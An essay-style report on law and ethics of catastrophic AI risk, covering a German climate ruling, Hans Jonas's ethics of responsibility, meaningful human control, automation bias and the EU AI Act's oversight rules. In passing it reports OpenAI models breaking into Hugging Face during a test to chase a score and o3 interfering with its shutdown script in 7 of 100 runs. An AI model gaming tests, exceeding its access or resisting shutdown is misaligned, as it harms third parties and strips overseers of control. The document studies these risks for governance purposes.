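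The summary in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) shows that the duty to protect was not what won the case. A plan that didn't aim at climate neutrality would have been manifestly unsuitable, but parliament had adopted that aim, and the judges found no breach. They relied on freedom instead:

1. The constitution obliges the state to halt climate change, so only a limited amount of carbon dioxide remains for Germany to emit.
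2. Emissions are largely irreversible, and the Act allowed the country to use up most of that amount by 2030.
3. Very sharp cuts would then have to follow, restricting almost everything people do.
4. The Act therefore already threatened the later freedom of people alive today, and parliament had to spread the burden more fairly.

Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) describes this as a right to a proportional distribution of freedom over time. Such a right avoids the non-identity problem because the complainants were already alive and claiming their own freedom in the 2030s and 2040s.

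People not yet born have a weaker legal position. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* recognises a duty to protect future generations but calls it "objective", meaning that it binds the state without giving any individual a matching right. This also avoids the non-identity problem, though it makes the duty harder to enforce. The court ruled that two environmental associations trying to sue as "advocates of nature" had no standing.

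The argument about freedom is hard to transfer to AI. It depends on Article 20a of the constitution, which covers the natural foundations of life and animals, and on a carbon budget that scientists can at least estimate, and AI has no equivalent of either. Perhaps a lawyer could build a similar argument from the German Ethics Council's worry about dependence. If hospitals and power companies come to rely on AI systems that the state may later have to switch off, those restrictions will be much harsher than early limits would have been. This is plausible, but without a budget it would be hard to show when limits had come too late.

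Another part of the order might apply more easily to other risks. Where the science is uncertain, parliament must take account of sufficiently reliable indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible. Germany must also seek international solutions and cannot excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. Both duties come from the environmental article, but the reasoning would suit any danger that crosses borders and could cause irreversible harm.

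### Voeneky's argument from human rights

Silja Voeneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg and a member of the German Ethics Council, was working on this problem in 2015, during a year at Harvard to write a book on existential risks from science and technology. Voeneky named AI as one of the hotly debated areas and, in the book's outline, *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights* (Voeneky, 2015), found it striking that the debate contained hardly any legal arguments.

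Voeneky worried that cost-benefit reasoning would become the only basis for new rules if lawyers didn't take part. Human rights already bind most states, and courts can enforce them. These rights also protect researchers, so a state that restricts dangerous experiments has to show that the limits are proportionate to the lives and health at stake, which estimating the expected number of lives saved or lost wouldn't require.

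The right to life has a much wider reach than the precautionary principle. Treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights oblige states to protect life as well as respect it, and Voeneky suggests that this could include making rules to reduce risks. Under a common version of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage. But Voeneky notes that this principle binds states only under certain environmental treaties, and that only some scholars think it applies more generally.

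Voeneky left open the hardest question, whether this duty covers improbable dangers that are not yet concrete. The CERN decision, which the outline cites on another point, answers this fairly clearly for German law but doesn't bind judges in Strasbourg or Washington. A right to life doesn't depend on an ideal of the future, but Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to humanity's "desirable development". Voeneky was also uneasy about that definition, because people disagree about what is desirable.

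In a later book chapter, *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Voeneky (2018) asks whether binding human rights can be pillars of a wider system for governing these risks, and stresses that humans are fully responsible for dangers they have created. This is very close to the Council's view of responsibility for machines.

One member's research doesn't commit the Council, but the Council had applied similar ideas itself. Its 2014 opinion on biosecurity covered research that others could misuse to cause mass harm, including experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The Council recommended legally requiring researchers to consult a national commission before starting the riskiest work. Voeneky observed a year later that nobody could say how likely a virus altered in this way was to escape from a laboratory. The Council's 2023 opinion on AI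 contains no comparable recommendation for the most capable models.

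## Does Hans Jonas's ethics of responsibility apply to advanced AI?

Jonas's ethics applies to advanced AI, and it offers a reason why there should be people at all, which the right to life could not. But its strictest rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, and Jonas never said clearly how plausible a threat must be before we have to stop.

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-Jewish philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany in 1933 and later taught in New York. His main work on ethics came out in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. It had readers well outside philosophy. Dinneen (2014) writes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that scholars generally regard the book as the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle.

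### How technology changed the reach of action

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), an early version of the book's first chapter, begins with a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. In this picture, people ploughed the earth and netted fish without doing lasting harm to either. They could do serious wrong only to one another, and the harm mostly fell on people nearby, soon after the act. Nobody needed expert knowledge to behave well, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that appeared generations later.

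Jonas argues that modern technology gives us a new duty to find out what our actions will do, because its effects spread across the world, add up and are often irreversible. But our ability to predict lags behind our ability to act, so he says we must also admit how little we know and hold back accordingly. OpenAI was in this position in July 2026, when it could train models capable of breaking into Hugging Face but did not foresee that they would.

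Jonas's list of older moral rules includes Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. He writes that all of these rules concern people who are alive at the same time as the person acting. This partly supports the claim that dignity-centred ethics excludes catastrophic risk, since it implies that its central principle, as Kant left it, doesn't cover people in the distant future. But AI is an easier case than the ones Jonas had in mind, because most people who would die in an AI catastrophe in 2035 are alive now and Kant's principle already covers them.

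### A duty that there be people

Kant also held that an act is wrong if its principle could not become a universal law without contradiction. Jonas replies that there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending, or of people today achieving happiness in a way that prevents later generations from existing. He therefore proposes a new imperative. One version reads, "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Another requires the effects of our actions to be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Jonas addresses the imperative to governments more than to individuals, because only collective action is powerful enough to violate it.

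Jonas argues that humanity ought to continue because responsibility can exist in the world only while people do, so our first responsibility is to keep it possible, in a passage from his book quoted in *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015). He doesn't justify the imperative by predicting that future people will be happy, and writes that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness permanently outweighs happiness.

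This argument links survival to dignity without adding up lives. For Kant, people have dignity because they can act morally, so a world without such beings would have no dignity in it. The reason to prevent extinction is therefore about as strong whether the future would hold a billion people or ten million billion. The non-identity problem also does not arise, because Jonas thinks we owe this duty to the "idea of Man" and not to particular people whose birth depends on our choices. He can agree with Parfit that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99%, but his reason is that the survivors could still take responsibility for what came next.

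The same reasoning can be harsh. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, quotes Jonas's view that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide but mankind never does. If everyone freely decided to have no children, Finneron-Burns would say nobody was wronged, while Jonas would say humanity had failed in an unconditional duty. A government that took him literally might feel entitled to force people to have children, which would use them merely as a means to preserve the species. An AI catastrophe doesn't raise this difficulty, because its victims would not have agreed to it.

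The word "genuine" extends the duty beyond survival. Jonas argues that whenever we replace "the human way of dealing with human problems" with an impersonal mechanism, we take away some of a person's dignity, whether or not the person consents. His examples in 1972 included giving schoolchildren drugs to make them willing to learn and calming aggressive people by stimulating their brains. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his answer to the suggestion that our descendants might not mind losing their dignity, "The absence of protest would then itself be the gravest accusation." His argument is close to the German Ethics Council's later worry about human authorship. It also suggests that he would object to an AI system that took over government, even if it kept everybody fed and content.

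TheCollector's *Hans Jonas on Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* objects that everything depends on what "genuine" means, and asks whether living in a city with a smartphone is genuine. Jonas can answer with another passage that Chernilo quotes, where he says that "to keep open the horizon of possibilities" matters more than any particular image of humanity. On this reading, life with smartphones counts as genuine because people can still give them up, while life under a system that nobody can ever correct does not.

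Jonas tried to ground his ethics in nature. He argued that living things strive to stay alive, so life is a value for itself, and that anyone near a newborn can see from its breathing alone that they ought to look after it. But the baby has a claim on us because it exists, and a child who will never be conceived has no such claim. Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas admits that his basic axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible alternatives. An official council in a country with many religions and philosophies could hardly base its advice on that preference. For AI it doesn't have to, because people who are already alive have good reason to object to being killed. Jonas's rule for making decisions when nobody knows the odds is more useful to such a council than his metaphysics.

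### Why bad forecasts come first

Jonas calls his method the "heuristics of fear". A heuristic is an aid to discovery, and Jonas thinks we often discover what we value by imagining its loss. Unlike fear of a violent death, fear for people who will live long after us does not arise on its own, so he thinks we have a duty to imagine their fate and let it affect us.

Jonas's practical rule is that we should pay more attention to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. One reason is that evolution makes small changes over vast periods, which keeps the risk low, while technology makes a few enormous ones. Another is that we may be free to take the first step in a new technology, but later steps are much harder to refuse.

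Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, then considers when we may gamble with other people's interests. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Almost everything we do affects others, so everyone gambles with interests that are not their own.
2. Staking everything that other people have is much more serious. A statesman may do it for their sake, but only to avert the greatest evil, for instance by going to war against an enemy who would otherwise destroy the country.
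3. Nobody may do it to bring about the greatest good.
4. Nobody may ever stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole".

The University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)* reproduces a passage in which Jonas applies the third step to technology. Technology's great gambles are impermissible, he writes, because people undertake them for progress and not to save what exists or to remedy something intolerable. A company that accepted a small chance of extinction in the hope of unlimited wealth would break both the third and fourth rules, however large the expected benefits.

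The fourth rule covers existential risk but not every catastrophe. Jonas would condemn an AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred million people, but on ordinary moral grounds. A developer could weigh a small risk of such an attack against benefits without breaking his absolute prohibition.

Jonas also reverses a step in Descartes, who treated everything doubtful as false in order to find something certain. When humanity is at stake, Jonas wants us to treat a doubtful but possible disaster as if it were certain. People can imagine endless possible disasters, though, including the black hole that the woman in Zurich feared. Jonas expected a science of forecasting to supply the scenarios, but he set no standard for them. The Federal Constitutional Court set one when it asked for a comprehensible account of how the disaster would happen, and Jonas's rule needs a similar standard.

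Günther Anders and Jean-Pierre Dupuy worked on the psychological side of the same problem. Anders, a fellow student of Jonas's, argued in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) that people can now produce far more than they can imagine. A bomber crew can kill 100,000 people, but nobody can picture or mourn that many deaths. This gap may help explain how AI developers can sincerely warn of extinction and then go back to work. Dupuy, a French philosopher, argued in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it. He recommends thinking of the catastrophe as our fixed future, so that we take it seriously enough to prevent it. That seems risky for AI, because the evidence doesn't show that doom is fixed and people who thought it was might give up.

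### Filling in the Council's five-part relation

The German Ethics Council analyses responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, to whom, before whom, for what, and under which norm. The table lists these parts for a company training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

| Part | Answer for the company | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The directors who approve the training and the staff who run and test it | Hundreds of people contribute, and each can point to the others |
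| To whom | Customers and anyone else the model could harm | Everyone alive, including billions who had no say |
| Before whom | The board, regulators, courts and the public | Nobody is left |
| For what | The decision to go ahead, and foreseeable misuse, escape or failure | Some abilities come to light only after training |
| Under which norm | Safety law, fundamental rights and the company's own rules | Penalties and compensation come too late |

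The relation works fairly well for a limited disaster. If a model shut down a hospital network, investigators could find out who approved its release and what they knew, and patients or their families could go to court.

Human extinction would leave no court, regulator or public. Jonas described a milder version of this problem in 1972. The unborn have no lobby, he wrote, and by the time they can complain, "we, the culprits, will no longer be there". Extinction would also remove the people who could complain, so the threat of damages would do little to restrain a company that expected either to succeed or to face no courts at all.

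But the Council's responsibility relation also allows people to answer for their decisions before any harm occurs. A company can answer to a regulator before it trains a model, and the regulator can refuse permission. After extinction, no one would be left to answer to, so the "before whom" part of the relation can only be satisfied in advance. The relation therefore supports prior approval more strongly than the Council's own recommendations do.

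Jonas's forward-looking responsibility does not require a tribunal. In the Vienna selection, he says that having control over other people's welfare includes an obligation for it. Parents are responsible for a baby whether or not a court exists. Similarly, a company with the power to endanger everyone would have a duty to everyone even if no state could enforce it, although a duty without a tribunal is easy to ignore.

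Even if responsibility depends on control, a company that loses control of its AI system keeps its obligation, just as parents who abandon a child keep theirs. The company had control when it decided to train the system and connect it to other computers, and giving up control of something dangerous is itself a use of power. Jonas's argument also doesn't require machines to be agents, because it concerns what people do with their power. Much like the Council, he thought that only living beings have purposes of their own.

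The Council also comments on acting under uncertainty, but it doesn't give bad forecasts priority, as Jonas does. On the loss of human skills, it prefers to observe carefully until a risk has become a relevant factor. Jonas would reply that observation is enough only if people can still change course afterwards.

### Jonas and the call to halt AI

People began applying Jonas to AI well before the arguments of 2023. In 2018 an article for FIfF, a German association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, used his heuristics of fear to criticise AI-based weapons. It pointed out that such weapons are useful to the companies that sell them and to regimes that want to kill dissidents, but that potential victims would judge their usefulness differently. This difference is a good reason to distrust calculations of benefit, but the article's example concerns deliberate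 killing, not loss of control.

The comparison with Eliezer Yudkowsky bears more directly on existential risk. Yudkowsky, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign the 2023 pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted governments to stop all large training runs worldwide, indefinitely. He expected a too-powerful AI built under present conditions to kill everyone, and called this "the obvious thing that would happen" in a passage quoted in BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023).

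Readers of Jonas have used the heuristics of fear to defend Yudkowsky's position. They argue that developers should hold back new technologies until there is enough evidence to dismiss the bad forecasts, which puts the burden of proof on developers, as Jonas wanted. However, Yudkowsky's position hardly needs this defence, since someone who thinks death is the likely outcome can reject the gamble out of ordinary prudence. Jonas matters more to people who put the chance of extinction at one or two per cent, because many of them think the benefits might justify the risk and he says they can't.

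The two men also differ over how far governments may go to enforce a halt. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction by AI. Jonas's second step might allow a government to risk a great deal to avert the greatest evil, but his fourth would forbid any response that could itself end humanity. Experts disagree about whether a nuclear war could do that.

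*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) takes from Jonas the obligation to ensure that humanity continues, and from Parfit the tools for thinking about it rigorously. But Parfit's reasoning can imply that a larger future population is more valuable, while Jonas asks only that genuine human life remain possible. An ethics of dignity can therefore adopt Jonas's obligation without accepting longtermist calculations about population size.

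### Does fear of the worst case paralyse?

Frightened people often freeze or look away. Jonas's defenders answer that the fear he has in mind is deliberate and educated, and prompts people to ask what they want to protect. Franzini Tibaldeo presents it as a guide to responsibility, meant to give people an emotional motive to act. The distinction is appealing, but a government that issued daily warnings of extinction couldn't be sure which kind of fear it would produce.

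The logical version of the objection is harder to answer. If we must avoid everything that might possibly end humanity, we may have to avoid nearly everything. Much of the evidence about advanced AI also comes from building and testing it, so a rule against building it until it is safe could prevent anyone from finding out whether it is. A developer might reasonably reply that tests in which models cheat or escape provide the knowledge that Jonas said we have a duty to seek.

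This reply justifies some experiments but not all. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker models and isolated computers, and they can stop between stages to examine the results. Jonas was not against technology. He accepted that his emphasis was one-sided, and defended it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault we are more likely to commit. AI companies are racing each other, so they are probably more likely to show too little caution than too much.

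Warnings can also be hard to disprove, because if nothing terrible happens, the alarmists can say that their warning worked. Jonas wrote that it would be most unjust to mock them afterwards, because "To have been wrong may be their merit." That may be true, but it is also possible that the danger never existed. People who warn about AI should therefore make predictions that we can check along the way, such as predictions about whether models will evade shutdown in tests, and change their minds if the predictions fail.

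### When doing without AI is also dangerous

*The standard case for delaying AI* points out that delay may also do harm, by postponing medical breakthroughs, shortening the lives of people alive today and leaving them with suffering they could have avoided. Jonas can't dismiss these losses as mere lack of progress, because curing a fatal disease surely counts as remedying something intolerable. His answer has to come from the fourth step of his argument, that even an intolerable evil does not entitle anyone to risk the whole of humanity.

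That answer fails if humanity is at stake either way. Suppose advanced AI might cause our extinction but might also be the only protection against an engineered pandemic that could do the same. The fourth step then forbids both going ahead and holding back. We would have to compare probabilities, which Jonas hoped to avoid.

Jonas could still ask whether the dangerous kind of AI is necessary, since a system that designs vaccines need not be able to break into computer networks. Where the risks of pausing and of continuing look similar, his wish to keep possibilities open favours a pause, because governments can usually end one, while extinction is permanent. This reasoning is fairly persuasive for a pause of a year or two, but much less so for a ban lasting decades, during which many people would die of diseases that AI might have cured.

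Companies also argue that if they stop, someone less careful will carry on. TheCollector says that anyone can train a large language model in a basement, which is true of small models, but frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and restrict. The argument about rivals is a good reason to seek an agreement between states, but a poor justification for risking extinction, since every competitor can make it about every other.

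### Jonas and tyranny

Jonas doubted that democracies would make sacrifices for the future. He considered whether a well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny might manage better, and thought that communist states had some advantages in imposing austerity. He also discussed Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Chernilo concludes that Jonas favoured a benevolent technocracy, and finds this hard to reconcile with Jonas having fled Nazi Germany. Chernilo adds that Jonas gives no clear limit to what people today, including poor people who can't yet lead a decent life, may have to sacrifice.

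Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the passages on tyranny as a further use of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas described the tyranny that an ecological disaster might force on us in order to persuade people to change voluntarily first. His phrase was "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". This reading fits much of the text, and Jonas did hope that the grim truth might inspire people without any lies. It doesn't clear him completely, because he seems to have meant it when he said that compulsion might become necessary.

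Jonas's politics can be separated from his imperative, and more easily in the case of AI. He was thinking of whole populations that would have to consume less, whereas restricting frontier AI mainly affects a few very large companies. Democracies already license reactors and medicines without becoming tyrannies. A tyranny that controlled advanced AI might also be very hard to remove, which would threaten the genuine human life Jonas wanted to preserve. The noble lie conflicts with dignity for the same reason as the borrower's false promise in Kant's example.

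### What the ethics bodies have taken from Jonas

Jonas is linked to the German Council mostly through one of its members, Armin Grunwald. In the abstract of his talk *Digitalisierung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, Grunwald asks what the debate about AI can learn from Jonas. He stresses that Jonas saw the greatest ethical problem in technology that works, because its unwanted effects become apparent only gradually. The effects of digital technology he lists are on democracy, social cohesion, jobs, individuality and our image of the human being, and he does not include extinction.

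This is faithful to Jonas, who worried more about slow disasters than about nuclear war. He feared that "processes initiated by us will run away from us on their own momentum", by which he meant growing production, consumption and population. The words could also describe software that escapes its owner, but Grunwald doesn't use them that way. Speaking about the Council's 2023 opinion, he recommended assessing each application carefully instead of holding utopian expectations or "fearing the demise of humans", according to Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word*.

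The European Group's 2018 principle of sustainability, which covers mankind's continued prospering, is very close to Jonas's imperative. But the Group did not say that a risk to humanity as a whole outweighs every expected benefit.

A reference to Jonas in an official document would be weak evidence that an ethics body had adopted his rule. The rule would have to change what the body recommended. The German Council would have to act on some dangers while they were still only conceivable, and reconsider its suggestion that open source methods help to ensure high standards. The European Group, which already calls for precaution, would have to say when developers must not go ahead at all.

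## Does human oversight cover loss of control over an AI system?

Human oversight only partly covers loss of control. European ethics bodies' reasons for keeping people in charge apply both to a benefits decision and to a system that nobody can stop. But oversight usually means that someone watches a system and corrects it, which works only while the system responds to correction. The EU's AI Act deals with loss of control mostly through separate rules, and much of their content came from the international debate about AI safety.

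### An idea from arms control

The demand for "meaningful human control" began with weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed it for weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies took up the principle in its 2018 statement, explaining that humans, not "computers and their algorithms", should ultimately remain in control and so be morally responsible. It also reported that most states at the UN weapons talks in Geneva wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that require no such control.

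The Group argued that if dignity is the foundation of human rights, people must be able to intervene meaningfully in matters that concern human beings "and their environment". Its main worry was software that manages people as if they were objects. But the argument also covers loss of control, because a system that nobody can stop takes away people's ability to intervene in a matter that concerns them.

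The Group could have gone further, since it observed that the software in autonomous weapons is not very different from that in civilian systems. Anyone who accepts this and wants to ban weapons outside meaningful control needs a reason to tolerate equally dangerous civilian software that is also outside such control. One possible reason is that people build weapons to kill, while civilian software kills only by accident. This difference affects how we judge the makers, but it matters much less to the people at risk.

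The second of the German Ethics Council's ten cross-cutting recommendations rules out using AI "at the expense of effective options to control it". The Council was worried about a gradual loss of responsibility. It thinks we cross a line, perhaps without noticing, when software that makes a process work better starts to replace people's moral competence. The Council therefore says that AI should assist human decisions, not replace them, and that every technical process must end with a person who has the power to decide and is both able and obliged to take responsibility.

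That last requirement suits a welfare office, where the process ends with a letter that an official can decline to sign. It works much less well for AI agents (software that carries out long tasks by itself), because an agent may take thousands of steps and a harmful one may come long before the end. The sentence about effective options is broader. It doesn't specify when people must be able to exercise control, so it can apply before anyone switches the system on.

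### What makes control meaningful

Neither body defined meaningful or effective control in any detail. The best-known attempt is Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), published nine days before the European Group's statement was ready. Van den Hoven, a philosopher, was the Group's rapporteur for that statement. He and Santoni de Sio argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on doesn't know enough to control anything. They then propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

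Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. One of their examples of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, apparently without mistakes, but relied on snow in the background. Its correct answers did not show tracking, because it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Similarly, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, their behaviour followed the test score and not the staff's reasons for running the test.

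Tracing means that at least one person who helped to design or operate the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it, so nobody has meaningful control.

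The idea of tracing comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to avoid the crash when it happens but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. A company whose AI system has escaped is in much the same position, which strengthens the case for prior approval.

Tracing also implies that if nobody is in a position to understand what a new model can do, its developer lacks meaningful control from the first day, even if the off switch works. The developer could reply that testing in stages puts its staff in a position to understand the model, which is a fair answer as long as the tests themselves are safe.

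Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. Similarly, a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen might be under the terrorist's control. They leave open whose reasons count as relevant, and a government could answer that a terrorist's reasons never count. Still, their theory explains what is wrong with loss of control better than it explains what is wrong with misuse.

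### From a benefits claim to a system nobody can stop

The idea soon spread beyond the military. *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies it to unforgiving situations in general, where fundamental rights and safety are at stake. These could include a benefits claim, a power grid and a runaway system, but the person in charge would need to do different things in each case.

| | Benefits decision | AI that helps run a power grid | A system nobody can stop |
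|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes or days | Seconds | Possibly faster than anyone notices |
| Scale | One household, or many if the error repeats | A region or country | No clear limit |
| Reversibility | Usually possible on appeal | Power returns, but some harm remains | Perhaps none |
| Resistance to correction | None | None, if the system only malfunctions | The system works around attempts to stop it |

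The first obstacle to human oversight is speed. On 28 April 2025 Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of electricity generation in five seconds, and most of mainland Spain and Portugal went dark. The blackout had no known link to AI, but it shows how little a person at a control desk can do once a grid starts to fail. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that involving a person does not guarantee effective control when systems operate at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

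Grid engineers already handle this by deciding in advance at what voltage or frequency equipment will disconnect, and automatic devices carry out the decision. People still control the grid in the philosophers' sense, because the devices respond to the engineers' reasons. So people can control a fast system, provided they set its limits beforehand and understand it well enough to choose the right ones.

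Getting those limits right matters more when the possible harm is larger and harder to reverse. An official can correct a wrongly refused claim, although the applicant may have lost a home in the meantime. Spain and Portugal had nearly all their power back by the morning after their blackout. An attack on several countries' grids at once might leave nobody able to send help, and a large enough disaster would leave no later chance to do better.

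Tired overseers and fast systems make oversight difficult, but a system that resists correction poses a different kind of problem because it can get around safeguards. In a 2025 experiment by the American non-profit Palisade Research, OpenAI's model o3 was given simple maths problems and told to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 out of 100 runs, it interfered with the shutdown script. An overseer of such a system can't rely on the stop button, and perhaps not on the system's own reports either.

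The ethical reasoning behind human oversight extends to loss of control more easily than the practice does. The Council wants a responsible person to keep effective options for control. If those options will disappear once a system is running, the person must use them earlier, by testing the system in isolation or deciding not to run it. This follows from the Council's recommendation, though the Council never drew that conclusion. However, deciding whether a system should exist is a job for a company's directors or a licensing authority, and it has very little in common with a clerk checking a score.

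### Oversight before the system acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical account of AI agents. They imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself. But if she only reviews the general pattern once a month, the agent may have sent a colleague's unpublished results to a journalist before she checks.

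Baum and colleagues propose doing most of the oversight in advance. The research leader writes down what the agent may do, what it must never do and when it has to stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects the records and revises the rules. They argue that an agent needs more detailed instructions than a human assistant would, because it hasn't absorbed the values of the workplace and a conversation may not correct its underlying tendencies.

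This is a good model for delegating ordinary work, and it fits the European bodies' view that responsibility stays with people. It is weaker against loss of control, because written rules protect nobody if the agent doesn't follow them. Baum and colleagues therefore also want technical containment. They cite a 2025 gathering of specialists that called containment for highly autonomous systems a research frontier, which implies that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

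### Do overseers really oversee?

The German Ethics Council states that people often trust automated results more readily than human ones. Its English summary cites no studies, but there is a good deal of evidence that people fail to catch machines' mistakes.

In 2014, for example, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The software may often have been right, but clerks were also short of time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they disagreed with the software, which made independent judgement harder.

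An experiment led by Thomas Dratsch in Cologne, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gives cleaner evidence because the researchers knew the right answers. They asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and made some suggestions wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones the figures were about 80% and 20%. So expertise helped, but the experts still did worse than a coin toss would on a yes-or-no question when the machine misled them. (They were choosing from several categories, which makes the comparison a little unfair.)

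Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran experiments on public sector decisions in the Netherlands and found no general tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This casts doubt on the Council's claim that people trust machines more than other people, but it doesn't show that people check either kind of advice properly.

The problem is probably worse for rare disasters. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts over time and anomalies come to seem familiar. Someone who has watched a system work correctly ten thousand times has good reason to expect it to work the next time. Overseers also get less practice at catching failures as a system becomes more reliable, so a very reliable system with a small chance of catastrophe is among the hardest for a person to oversee.

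Officials in public administration normally have to explain why they depart from a system's recommendation. The German Ethics Council suggests examining whether they should instead have to justify following it. This might help in a welfare office, although busy officials could soon start pasting in a standard justification. This requirement can't help when a system acts before anyone reads its recommendation.

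In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. A company therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by putting a person at the end of the process.

### Somebody to blame

Critics suspect that when overseers can't do the job, organisations employ them to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies raised this concern in 2018, when it asked whether people would be placed among machines "just to absorb liability" or would be in a good position to take responsibility.

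That same month, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber had set the car's emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving and relied on the safety driver to intervene. The driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver behaved badly, but Uber had chosen a design that depended on someone staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

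In a 2022 article, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the functions these policies give them, and that the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier to use flawed software. He wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a fairly strong reply, at least in theory. They say tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not just someone to blame afterwards. Holding someone responsible without giving them real control would be unfair, and courts might find it hard to enforce. On this view, a crumple zone is evidence that meaningful control was missing, so the objection counts against sham oversight but not against the ideal of meaningful control. However, a legislator who requires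 oversight without checking that it works will probably get sham oversight.

Blaming an overseer would be especially pointless after a loss of control. The overseer may have had a few seconds to act and a stop button that did nothing, while the directors had months to decide whether to run the system.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include software that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits, and safety components used in supplying electricity. So the Act already covers the first two cases in the table.

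Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
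- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some facial recognition systems, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

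The requirement about over-reliance is weak, because the Cologne radiologists would probably have said they knew computers make mistakes. The stop button requirement matters more for loss of control. The provider must design the system so that a person can halt it, so a company that sold grid software that evaded its stop button would break the law before any disaster happened. This requirement goes further than anything in the German Ethics Council's opinion.

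The main limit of Article 14 is its scope. It covers only high-risk AI systems, which the Act classifies by their intended use, and the list of high-risk uses does not include trying to break into computers during a test. Article 14 would not have applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face, although people needed a working way to stop those models more urgently than most welfare offices need one for the AI systems they use.

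Enforcement of Article 14 also seems to lag behind the rest of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for welfare and grid software. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the package on 7 May 2026, according to the European Commission. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the rules that authorities began to enforce in August 2026, which do not include the oversight of high-risk systems.

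### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

That list includes the rules on the most capable models. The Act treats general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, separately from the systems that companies build with them. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced of these models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

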